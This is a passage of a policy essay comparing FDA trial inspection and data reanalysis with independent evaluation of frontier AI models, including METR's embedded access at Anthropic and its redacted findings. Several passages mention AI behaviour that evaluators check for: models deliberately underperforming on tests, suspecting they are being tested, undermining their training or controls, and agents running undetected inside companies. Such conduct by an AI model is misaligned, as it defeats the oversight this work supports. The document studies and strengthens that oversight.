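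After a serious finding, the FDA can leave out the site's data and see whether the drug still appears to work. It can also send the investigator a public warning letter or disqualify them from testing experimental drugs. If it finds a pattern of false data at a company, a 1991 policy lets it stop reviewing the company's applications until the company has shown which data are sound. This policy gives companies a strong reason to check their own sites before the FDA does.

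### What inspections miss

The FDA visits very few clinical trial sites. The health department's inspector general estimated in *The Food and Drug Administration's Oversight of Clinical Trials* (2007) that the agency had inspected about 1 percent of them between 2000 and 2005. GAO counted about 100 inspectors for this work. One FDA database lists over 350,000 people who have run trial sites since the 1990s, and it covers only some of them. Inspections peaked in 2017 and then declined, partly because of the pandemic. Between 2018 and mid-2023, the agency did not finish about 30 percent of one common type of inspection within the requested time.

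Few inspections lead to penalties. From 2012 to 2020, 3 percent ended in the most serious grade. The Food and Drug Law Institute's *Compliance Challenges for Clinical Research Sites* reports a rate of 1.7 percent across about 5,600 inspections from 2019 through 2024, with another 22 percent in the middle grade. These low rates may mean that most sites are sound, especially since the FDA tries to visit the riskier ones. But inspectors told GAO they were frustrated that problems such as failing to follow the protocol did not lead to more serious grades. GAO spoke to only 15 inspectors, so their frustration may not be typical.

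Even an inspector's serious findings can stay in a regulator's files while doctors rely on the trial's published claims. Charles Seife, in *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2015), found 57 published trials in which inspectors had reported significant violations at one or more sites. In 22 of them, the violations included false information. The 57 trials led to 78 journal articles, only three of which mentioned the violations. Seife's sample came from heavily redacted documents that he could match to publications, so it does not show how common misconduct is.

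The antibiotic telithromycin, sold as Ketek, is a worse case because the regulator knew about the fabricated data. FDA advisers had worried about liver damage, so the sponsor ran a safety study with about 24,000 patients at some 1,800 medical practices. An Alabama doctor who enrolled about 400 of them, more than anyone else, had fabricated data. FDA inspectors found the fraud in 2002, and she later went to prison. David Ross, who had reviewed the drug at the FDA, wrote in *The FDA and the Case of Ketek* (2007) that the agency presented the study to its advisers in January 2003 without telling them about the fraud, and that they voted for approval. The FDA eventually set the study aside and approved the drug in 2004, relying partly on reports from countries where it was already on sale. After cases of severe liver injury, the agency withdrew two of the drug's three approved uses in 2007.

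The inspectors picked the right site, and their inspection of the Alabama practice worked, but the people advising on approval did not get the finding. An AI evaluator who discovers a serious problem in M's test records will achieve just as little if the people deciding on M's release never hear about it.

### The records an AI developer would have to show

For a dangerous capability test, the source records are mostly computer files. An inspector of M's test would need four kinds:

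- Complete transcripts of the attempts, including M's written reasoning, every command it gave and every reply from its tools. These would reveal a refusal or a broken network scanner that the developer had counted as a failure by M.
- Run logs, which record when each job started and stopped, what computing power it used and why it ended.
- Model identifiers, including the hash of the weights and the settings for each run, so that the inspector can confirm that the testers used the right version of M throughout.
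- Discarded runs, with the name of the person who discarded each one and the reason.

Unlike a drug inspector, an inspector at M's developer could search all the records. But if M used its full allowance of 50 million tokens on each of its 300 attempts, the transcripts would contain 15 billion tokens. Nobody can read that much, so the inspector would search the transcripts for signs of trouble with software and closely read a random sample. Suppose 15 of the 300 transcripts contain a fault that the developer has overlooked. A random sample of 60 has a 97 percent chance of including at least one of them, but a sample of 5 has only a 23 percent chance. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer's report to the European Commission's AI Office includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The office can ask for more, and it would have to do so to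 check for faults of this kind.

An inspector can't tell from a sample of transcripts whether a run is missing. To check, the inspector needs the computing cluster's job records or the bills for rented servers. A developer could alter those too, since it controls its systems. If it sent an outside body a hash of each day's logs as the tests proceeded, the inspector could detect later changes, much as an audit trail in a drug trial shows when a nurse has corrected an entry.

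An inspection depends on the developer having kept the files. GAO found that the FDA has trouble citing serious faults in a common type of study for generic drugs because the regulations do not require the people running those studies to keep certain records or follow the protocol. An inspector who arrives at an AI developer after the testers have deleted their pilot runs would have the same trouble unless the developer had promised to keep them.

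### Three levels of access

Outsiders usually get access to the model and run their own tests, rather than seeing these records. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them, and how long they have. It then combines these into three access levels.

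At the first level, evaluators can send prompts to the model and read its answers and written reasoning. They can use versions without refusal training, switch off the filters and try earlier checkpoints. The developer gives them the system prompt, a list of dangerous topics in the training data, and short statements about its own results, such as that these are consistent with everything the evaluators found. Evaluators can check whether the model does dangerous things when prompted skillfully, but they learn much less when it fails to do them.

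At the second level, evaluators can also fine-tune the model on their own data, control how it chooses each token, and see the probabilities it assigned to the alternatives. They could train M on hacking examples, for instance, to bring out a hidden ability. They also get a detailed description of how the developer ran its tests, so they can judge the method.

At the third level, evaluators can inspect and alter the model's internal activity, which may reveal whether the model is deliberately underperforming. They also get the developer's full internal reports and transcripts. Charnock and colleagues consider this level beyond the current state of the art.

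A drug inspector starts with the patients' charts, but an AI evaluator would get the equivalent, the test transcripts, only at the top level of access. Ordering the levels this way makes sense if the main purpose is to find out what a model can do. To check a developer's report, however, an evaluator needs the transcripts more than the model's internal activity, and can read them without access to the weights. Charnock and colleagues allow developers to mix levels, so M's developer could offer third-level information with first-level access to the model. That would be easy to arrange and useful for a first inspection.

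Charnock and colleagues also use the levels to interpret the EU's Code, which requires "appropriate" access for external evaluators. The Code says that this may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and they match one level to each. According to them, the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. METR had half that long with Mythos 5.1, and outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Developers who sign the Code normally have to use independent external evaluators, but they are exempt if their model is "similarly safe" or if they search early and can't find anyone qualified. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty in their risk assessment. This second exemption could matter a good deal while so few organisations do this work.

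### Who has been let in

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as its staff. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the finished model shortly before release is too late. Developers use their models internally long before then, and some risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model.

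METR tried a broader arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, with unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started running on a small scale without anyone's knowledge, but could not have made such an operation hard to shut down.

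The companies had no right to approve the public report, but any of them could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it, so readers could not have distinguished a company that left after seeing an unfavorable draft from one that METR never approached. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relations with companies influenced which redactions it contested.

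In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. The company had promised this a month earlier, and the announcement came shortly after the White House Accord, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Six METR staff got company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The first assessment to result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team did the work of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing, staffing and AI use.

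OpenAI followed in November, naming Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will look for signs that models try to undermine their own training or controls, or those of their successors. Apollo has the right to publicly explain the limits it worked under. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that promise.

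Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, mostly run their own tests on models that developers give them access to under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic have also shown both agencies how their safeguards work and where known weaknesses lie, according to Charnock and colleagues. The British institute publishes many of its results itself, including those from the Zero Energy test.

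| Arrangement | Scope | Duration | Who publishes | Who may redact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at four companies | AI agents that the companies use internally | February 16 to March 16, 2026 | METR, without company approval | Each company, for its own non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic | First assessment: how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | August 12 to October 29, 2026 | METR, with no veto for Anthropic | Anthropic, but METR can disclose that it did |
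| Four assessors at OpenAI | Alignment, safeguards and monitoring, with a separate scope for each assessor | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo | Each assessor | OpenAI, which can also request delays |
| UK and US government testers | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | Varies, sometimes under a week before release | The institutes and the developers | Depends on each agreement |

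Any of these would be of limited help in checking M's cyberattack report. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the closest thing to an inspection of test records, an on-site review of the quality of OpenAI's internal evaluations. But those evaluations concern deception and similar behaviour, whereas M's report is about its capabilities. Government testers do examine dangerous capabilities, and a second test of M would be valuable. If its result differed from the developer's, though, someone would still have to examine the developer's records to find out why.

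Close access is worth the trouble, since METR reports that one of its staff found several previously unknown weaknesses in a company's internal monitoring.

### An inspector and a guest

A doctor who runs a drug trial has to let the FDA see and copy the records, and a sponsor whose sites refuse risks losing its application. METR can see only what Anthropic agrees to show it. If Anthropic ended the visit, METR could complain publicly but could not get back in. The EU's AI Act gives the Commission power to demand access to a model and appoint experts to evaluate it, but an evaluator hired by the developer can't use that power.

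Drug inspectors can also compare sites. If patients at 199 clinics have about the same rate of side effects and those at one clinic have none, the FDA knows to inspect that clinic. In M's case there is only one site, and a fault there may affect every result. The evaluator needs other comparisons, such as with results from the same tests on an earlier model, with an outside laboratory's results on the same tasks, or between the results of two teams of testers at the company. An evaluator who works at several developers can compare their methods, which is a good reason not to give each company its own evaluator.

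The AI evaluator also has some advantages. The FDA mostly arrives after a trial has finished, when it is too late to correct a patient's treatment. An embedded evaluator can watch the tests and point out a broken tool while there is still time to repeat the attempt. Eleven weeks at one company is also long enough to learn which questions to ask. However, an evaluator who spends that long with the testers may start to care about being liked by them, which is less of a risk for an inspector who visits a clinic once.

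### The argument over METR's independence

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

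The argument about money has two parts. First, METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, which the companies sell. Second, METR received $10 million through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. That programme got its money from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic and whose former chief executive now works there. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR but concedes there is no proof.

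The evaluators' lack of legal power should rank first among these objections, though Gyges ranks it last. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't send its supervisors away. Even if Anthropic replaced METR with an organisation that had no friends at the company and took no tokens, the new organisation would still need Anthropic's permission to stay.

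METR's defenders can point to the doubts it has published about Anthropic's February and August risk reports. METR's terms have also improved. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company has no such veto over the embedded team's work. Better evaluators would also be hard to find, because Anthropic wants people who understand how tests of advanced models can go wrong, and most people with that knowledge have worked at AI companies or alongside their staff.

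Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and notice when an evaluator has been too friendly. She works at METR but was writing for herself. Outsiders would then not have to rely on METR's judgement, though they would still have to trust it not to lie.

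This is the best reply to Gyges, but the report on Anthropic shows how far practice falls short of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say so and published a table of what it could and could not discuss, but readers could not examine the evidence. On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the business and science committee of Britain's House of Commons, asked for the full report. White, who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused on December 4 but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11 (Byrne, 2026).

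METR's record of unwelcome conclusions counts in its favour, and its social ties do not prove that it got anything wrong. Readers can reasonably give full weight to its conclusions where the evidence is public, but where the evidence is redacted they are relying on METR's word, so its social ties matter there. A second evaluator with different funding and the same access would help more than a promise from METR to avoid such ties.

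### Keeping secrets

Developers have good reason to limit what evaluators see, because someone could steal dangerous material from the evaluator and a competitor could learn valuable methods.

METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole one of its keys to public AI models and used up a large amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an access point that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive in either case, but it regards both as near misses. An evaluator with a version of M that never refuses would be a more attractive target, and its own staff could also misuse the model.

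The main remedy is to leave the dangerous material with the developer. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators work through an interface that lets them run, probe or fine-tune the model while the weights stay on the developer's servers. For sensitive documents, they suggest reading rooms on the company's premises. Accounts should expire automatically, give each person only the access their task requires, and log what that person does, so that the evaluator has its own audit trail. Some newer tools would let outsiders run computations on data they can't see, but these are still slow and awkward for large models.

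Trade secrets are harder to protect because evaluators remember what they learn. An evaluator who visits OpenAI after Anthropic may reveal one of Anthropic's training methods just by asking a well-informed question. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. Contracts and cooling-off periods before an evaluator can work for a rival would also help.

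Drug regulators solved much of this problem by keeping some of what they see from the public. FDA reviewers read a sponsor's manufacturing secrets, and an employee who leaks them commits a crime. Byrne's request for a confidential copy applies the same idea, although a committee of politicians seems less suited to holding training secrets than an agency with secure rooms and trained staff.

The public still needs some assurance that a company is not redacting embarrassing facts and calling them trade secrets. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators read and assessed each of the five passages Anthropic had removed from one of its own reports. They thought publishing any of them would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, though they would have labelled one redaction differently. Any developer that lets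 evaluators see its full report could have its redactions checked this way with almost no extra effort. The check is less useful when most of the important evidence is redacted, because readers then learn only that someone else found it convincing.

An inspection also takes staff time, since somebody has to set up accounts and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues propose using standard terms, so that the parties do not negotiate from scratch each time, and having one person at the company coordinate the visit. A developer that keeps its run logs in order will have much less to do.

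### A checklist for a first inspection

The following steps assume a small team with two or three weeks at M's developer.

1. Agree on the terms in writing. They should cover the records, the length of the visit, the right to publish and the limits on redaction. If the developer ends the visit early, the team may say so publicly.
2. Ask the developer, before the visit, to stop deleting anything connected with the tests, including pilots.
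3. Compute the hash of the weights that the testers used and of the weights that customers will get, and watch while the developer's staff do it.
4. Compare the list of reported runs with the cluster's job records. Get an explanation for every run that is missing from the list.
5. Choose the transcripts yourself. Take 60 at random, then add any run that ended early and any that a tester marked as odd.
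6. In each transcript, look for refusals, broken tools, exhausted token allowances and signs that M suspected a test. Count how many of the reported failures were fair attempts.
7. Read the history of changes to the tasks, the scoring program and the pass mark. Pay most attention to changes that came after the first results.
8. Have the testers repeat the positive control and a few of M's attempts while you watch.
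9. Interview the testers without their managers. Ask what they would have tried with another month, and whether anyone told them to stop.
10. Write down each problem and whether it could change the finding that M is below the threshold. Give the developer a fixed time to reply, and send both documents to whoever decides on M's release.
11. Publish the findings with a list of what you asked to see and did not get.

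## Reanalysing the developer's raw results

Even after confirming that M's 300 transcripts are genuine, an inspector may still have to take the developer's conclusion on trust. Checking that conclusion requires someone to obtain and reanalyse the raw results, as the FDA routinely does with drug trials. The closest AI case is METR's work on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but the public has seen little of the evidence that mattered most in that work.

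### What the FDA's statisticians work with

A drug application contains the sponsor's report on each trial and the data on each patient. For trials that began after December 17, 2016, the sponsor has to supply these data in standard formats from a nonprofit called CDISC. One set of files holds the measurements much as the clinics recorded them, with a row for each blood test or symptom score. Another holds the values the sponsor calculated from them, such as each patient's improvement after 12 weeks. A separate file defines every variable. Since all companies use the same layout, reviewers can run the same software on every application.

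The FDA also asks for the programs that produced the calculated values and the main results. The application has to cover every relevant trial, including foreign and failed ones, which is why the agency had files on the 22 antidepressant trials that were never published in a journal.

A statistician at the agency usually first tries to reproduce the sponsor's main result. If the results differ, the sponsor has made an error or a choice that it didn't write down. The statistician then changes the doubtful assumptions. Suppose 200 patients take a drug, and the 170 who finish the trial improve by 10 points on average, compared with 6 for the placebo group. The sponsor assumes that the 30 who dropped out would also have improved by 10, so it reports a benefit of 4 points. If the dropouts improved only as much as the placebo group, the benefit is 3.4 points, and if they didn't improve at all,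 it is 2.5. The statistician can also leave out data from a suspicious clinic or check whether the benefit comes from a single country.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has traditionally received long reports on each trial, with tables and listings, but hasn't routinely asked for data files that its assessors could analyse themselves. An assessor who doubts a result sends the company a question, and the company runs the extra analysis. In 2022 the EMA began a pilot in which it analyses patient-level data from some applications. The older method is cheaper, but it leaves the company in control of the analysis, and assessors have to know what to ask for.

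### Two trials of aducanumab

Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid plaques, the protein deposits found in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its sponsor, Biogen, ran two trials with the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with about 1,640 patients in each. The primary endpoint was the change in dementia severity over 78 weeks, measured on an 18-point scale.

In March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. Seven months later, with more data, it announced that EMERGE had succeeded. Patients on the high dose declined 0.39 points less than those on placebo, a difference of about 22 percent. In ENGAGE, high-dose patients did very slightly worse than those on placebo.

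Biogen argued that the ENGAGE trial had failed because fewer of its patients got the full dose for long enough, and because a few of them declined unusually fast. The FDA's clinical reviewers were sympathetic. Tristan Massie, the agency's statistical reviewer, had the same patient-level data and disagreed. He objected that the explanation relied on subgroups Biogen had picked after seeing the results, and he found little sign that patients who lost more plaque declined more slowly. He also worried about blinding, because about 35 percent of patients on the high dose developed brain swelling, which could have revealed to them and their families that they were taking the drug. The dementia scale depends partly on what families report. Massie concluded that the data did not establish a benefit.

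In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether EMERGE could reasonably serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and none said yes. The agency approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021, and three advisers resigned. The FDA used its accelerated approval programme, which let it rely on the loss of plaque as reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients, although its officials had told the advisers that they were not using plaque in that way.

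The FDA required another trial to confirm aducanumab's benefit. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, largely limited coverage to patients in clinical trials, and few people took the drug. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial, for reasons it said were unrelated to safety or efficacy. Nobody has settled which of the two original trials gave the correct result.

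Massie's reanalysis identified the weak points in Biogen's case, but it didn't persuade his own agency, and he had no power to stop the approval. The EMA recommended against the drug in December 2021, even though it usually works with less raw data. By then its assessors could read Massie's detailed review, which may have helped them.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR did a similar review of Anthropic's claims about automated AI research, with no regulator involved. It objected that the argument in the company's February 2026 report left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it could do all of it.

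The next risk report, published in August, lists policy changes that include an updated threshold for automated AI research. A dramatic speed-up caused by automation is enough to cross that threshold, so the pace of research had become relevant to safety precautions.

The public report was fairly reassuring on this point. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports Anthropic's position that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed. Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into Anthropic's products and internal systems. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company also disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", which appeared to be stronger than its best released model and which it did not plan to release.

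METR read a private version of the same report, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. Anthropic wrote in the public version that research was faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate a speedup of 1.97 times on one of the company's leading indicators. It thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

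The public sentence could be true and still mislead. The FDA's limit of 1.8 for a diabetes drug's risk ratio applies to the upper end of the confidence interval, so a drug with an estimated ratio of 1.79 would almost certainly exceed it. Anthropic's estimate of 1.97 similarly rules out very little, because the company considers a figure above 2 plausible. Anthropic did not have to commit to a limit for the upper end.

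METR published its review on November 5, about twelve weeks after the report. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra went further, concluding from her METR colleagues' findings and Anthropic's policy that "dramatic acceleration" had already happened. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes her post in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

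### How METR got to "about twice"

On the same day, METR published its longer assessment, which covers the period up to October. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models are less tuned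 to benchmarks than other companies' are.

Brinsa points out that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the pace of progress. Including unreleased models makes that reading much harder to defend and raises the estimate from the roughly 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card to 1.9. A list of released models has the same weakness as a search for published antidepressant trials, because the company decides what appears in it.

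METR's figure also doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's, because the two use different baselines. Anthropic compared its pace of research with what it would be without AI, and METR compared it with the company's earlier pace. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, the pace without that help would be 1.2, so AI has multiplied it by about 1.7. The real multiple would be somewhat higher, since researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period. The pace can therefore double even if AI alone would not have doubled it, so a threshold that depends on both how fast research is moving and how much AI contributes needs a stated baseline.

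A drug regulator would not accept some of METR's other evidence. In informal polls on Slack, a workplace messaging service, staff said on average that the strongest internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Overall progress may speed up by less, because an engineer who sets up ten experiments in a day may still wait weeks for a training run. METR also couldn't use the unreleased models directly, so it analysed Anthropic's measurements without being able to repeat them. Similarly, the FDA reanalyses a sponsor's trials but doesn't run new ones.

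### What the company removed

According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations and that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

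The missing analysis of bottlenecks is a serious loss. If research is waiting for computing power, faster coding may soon stop helping and the acceleration will level off, but if nothing is holding research back, the pace could double again. Mowshowitz reads METR as having found no bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration, but readers can't check the analysis behind that finding.

By contrast, Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who had seen only its internal risk report. When an evaluator sees more raw evidence, the company may want to redact more of the review, so better access can make a review more accurate but harder for the public to check.

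White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, wrote to the parliamentary committee that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. This is somewhat reassuring, because a company has little reason to endorse an exaggerated account of how close it is to its own threshold. Anthropic's agreement would be much less reassuring if METR had concluded that progress was slow.

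### What outsiders can check afterwards

The FDA doesn't publish patient-level data either, but it does publish its own reviews when it approves a drug. The law requires it to do so within 30 days if the drug has a new active ingredient. The published package must include a summary of disagreements within the review team and how the agency resolved them, so anyone can read Massie's argument and tables alongside the memos of the officials who overruled him.

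Until recently, the public learned much less about rejections. In 2015 Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 rejection letters with what the companies had announced. Companies had issued no press release for 11 of them, and the press releases for another 13 mentioned none of the agency's reasons. In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 past letters, mostly about drugs it later approved. That September it released 89 more, including letters about drugs it had not approved, and promised to publish new ones promptly.

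| | Aducanumab | Pace of Anthropic's research |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | The FDA had data on each patient | METR saw extensive internal data but could not rerun the tests |
| Reviewer's analysis | Public, with the main tables | Public, without most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Disagreement | Dissenting review published in full detail | METR's doubts published, and a note that its team was not unanimous |
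| Who decides on redactions | The FDA, under disclosure law | Anthropic |

The last row matters most. A sponsor can ask the FDA to keep something secret, but the agency decides, and a court can review the decision. Anthropic decides for itself what to keep secret, and METR can only tell readers that something important is missing. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. An arbitrator with security clearance and no stake in the outcome could rule on disputed passages without publishing any of them.

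Nobody outside the company is required to ask for a review. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some say in how the company is run, could request an outside review of the August report but had not done so. He also finds it odd that the August report leaves cyberattacks out of its core threats. If M were an Anthropic model, a review of that report would not have covered M's 300 failures.

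### What developers could hand over now

M's test is much easier to reanalyse than the speed of a company's research because it consists of separate attempts that each succeeded or failed. Four drug-approval practices would work for it without new law or new science.

The first is a standard format. Cotra complains that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Parts of such a format already exist. In 2025 Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, which covers, for example, how testers elicited the model's abilities, how they graded its answers and which human scores they used for comparison. Inspect, the AI Security Institute's free testing software, saves the underlying data from each attempt in a structured log. M's developer could supply a table with one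 row per attempt, giving the task, the hash of the weights, the version of the prompt, the tokens used, the reason the attempt ended, the score, and the name of anyone who excluded the attempt.

An outsider could learn a good deal from that table, even without any transcripts. Suppose it shows that a network scanner crashed in all ten attempts at six of the tasks, or 60 of the 300 attempts. Those six tasks then didn't fairly test M. With 24 tasks left, the upper limit on the share of such attacks that M could do rises from 9.5 to about 12 percent. That is a small change, but if the six tasks were the only ones that involved breaking into a network, the report's results would not show whether M can do that.

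The developer should also give the reviewer every transcript, including those from pilots and discarded runs. The reviewer can look for common faults in a selection, but needs the full set to recalculate the result.

With the transcripts, the reviewer can rerun the scoring without running M again. Inspect can already apply a new scoring program to old logs. Suppose a task counts as solved when M reports a password hidden on the target machine, and the program searches M's final answer for the exact text. In one attempt, M finds the password and logs in with it, but its final answer is only that it "gained access". The program records a failure. A reviewer who searches the whole transcript finds a success, and under the test plan that one success means the developer must carry out a full assessment. Rerunning the scoring takes very little computing compared with 300 new attempts, and it catches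 errors like this one, which make a model look too weak.

However, the reviewer can't see the results of anything the testers didn't try. If M would have succeeded with a better prompt than the testers used, the transcripts won't include that success.

Finally, reviewers who disagree should say so in public. METR has partly done this by publishing both its original review of the February report and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see what it thought before Anthropic made changes. For the October assessment, it could have added a short statement from the members who did not accept "about twice", giving the figure they preferred and their reasons. Massie's dissent was useful because he explained which of Biogen's assumptions he rejected.

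### Hazards, secrets and judgement

The obstacle people mention first is dangerous content. A transcript of a biological test may contain instructions that nobody should publish, and one of M's transcripts might describe a flaw in software that hospitals still use. This is a good reason to withhold transcripts from the public but a weak reason to withhold them from a reviewer, who can read them on the developer's premises or in a government laboratory. The table of attempts contains almost nothing hazardous, and the developer could usually publish it after giving the tasks neutral names.

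Trade secrets are harder to separate from the evidence. A drug company's most valuable secrets are often about manufacturing, and patients' results reveal little about that, so the FDA can publish the results and withhold the manufacturing details. The same division works for most tests of M, since knowing how many tokens it used on task 17 would not help a competitor much. But when the question is how fast a developer's research is moving, the evidence consists of figures for algorithmic progress, which are themselves trade secrets. Sam McCandlish, who oversees Anthropic's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster. If he's right, publishing them would increase the danger that METR was trying to measure. Having a second evaluator review them confidentially would avoid that,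 and publishing them later, once the methods are out of date, would also help.

Neither would help much with results that rest on judgement. A second statistician with EMERGE's data will get the same 0.39 points, even if they interpret the result differently. But a second evaluator could not recalculate METR's 80 percent from a data file, because it is a subjective estimate by people who had read the documents and interviewed staff. Anthropic's own staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration came from AI.

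The FDA has the same difficulty when it weighs a drug's benefits against its harms, and its advisory committees have a practice worth copying. Each adviser votes on a specific question and then explains the vote on the record. An AI evaluator could ask each team member to write down an estimate and the evidence for it before the team discusses the matter, and then publish all the estimates with the sensitive passages removed. If six people who had seen the redacted material put the acceleration between 1.8 and 2.2 times, a reader would have better grounds for accepting "about twice" than if their estimates ranged from 1.2 to 4.

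## Watching for harm after release

All the evidence on M so far predates its release. Once M is public, millions of people may use it, some of them for attacks that no tester thought of, and their use can show whether the finding of "below threshold" was right. Drug regulators have long collected such evidence because trials miss some harms. AI developers also collect a lot of it, but they decide how much to share.

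### What trials can't find

If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a sponsor would have to give the drug to about 30,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case. That is ten times as many people as in a large Phase 3 trial. One case would prove little, because that patient might have fallen ill without the drug. Trials also tend to exclude people who are pregnant, very frail or taking several other medicines, and most end too soon to reveal a harm that takes years to develop.

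The FDA therefore keeps collecting evidence after approval. When a company learns of an adverse event that is both serious and unexpected, it must report the event within 15 calendar days. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, serious events include deaths, hospital stays, lasting disabilities and birth defects. An event is unexpected if the drug's label doesn't list it, or lists only a milder form. The company reports other events every quarter for three years, and then once a year.

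Several details of this rule would suit AI. The company must report an event whether or not it thinks the drug caused it, and reporting is not an admission that the drug did, so the company has less reason to spend the 15 days arguing about causes. Overdose and abuse count as adverse events, so the company can't leave out harm from misuse. It must also investigate each serious, unexpected case and keep its records for ten years. If it fails to report, the FDA can withdraw the drug's approval.

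The report form has fields for the dose, the lot number, and whether the problem stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug and returned when they restarted it. An AI developer could answer the last question better because it can rerun a logged request on the same weights as often as it likes.

Doctors, nurses and patients can also report harm, though they usually aren't required to. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists*, a 2026 review, explains that these voluntary reports can reveal rare reactions that trials missed, and that many discoveries begin when a clinician suspects a link between a drug and a reaction.

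### From 20 reports to a signal

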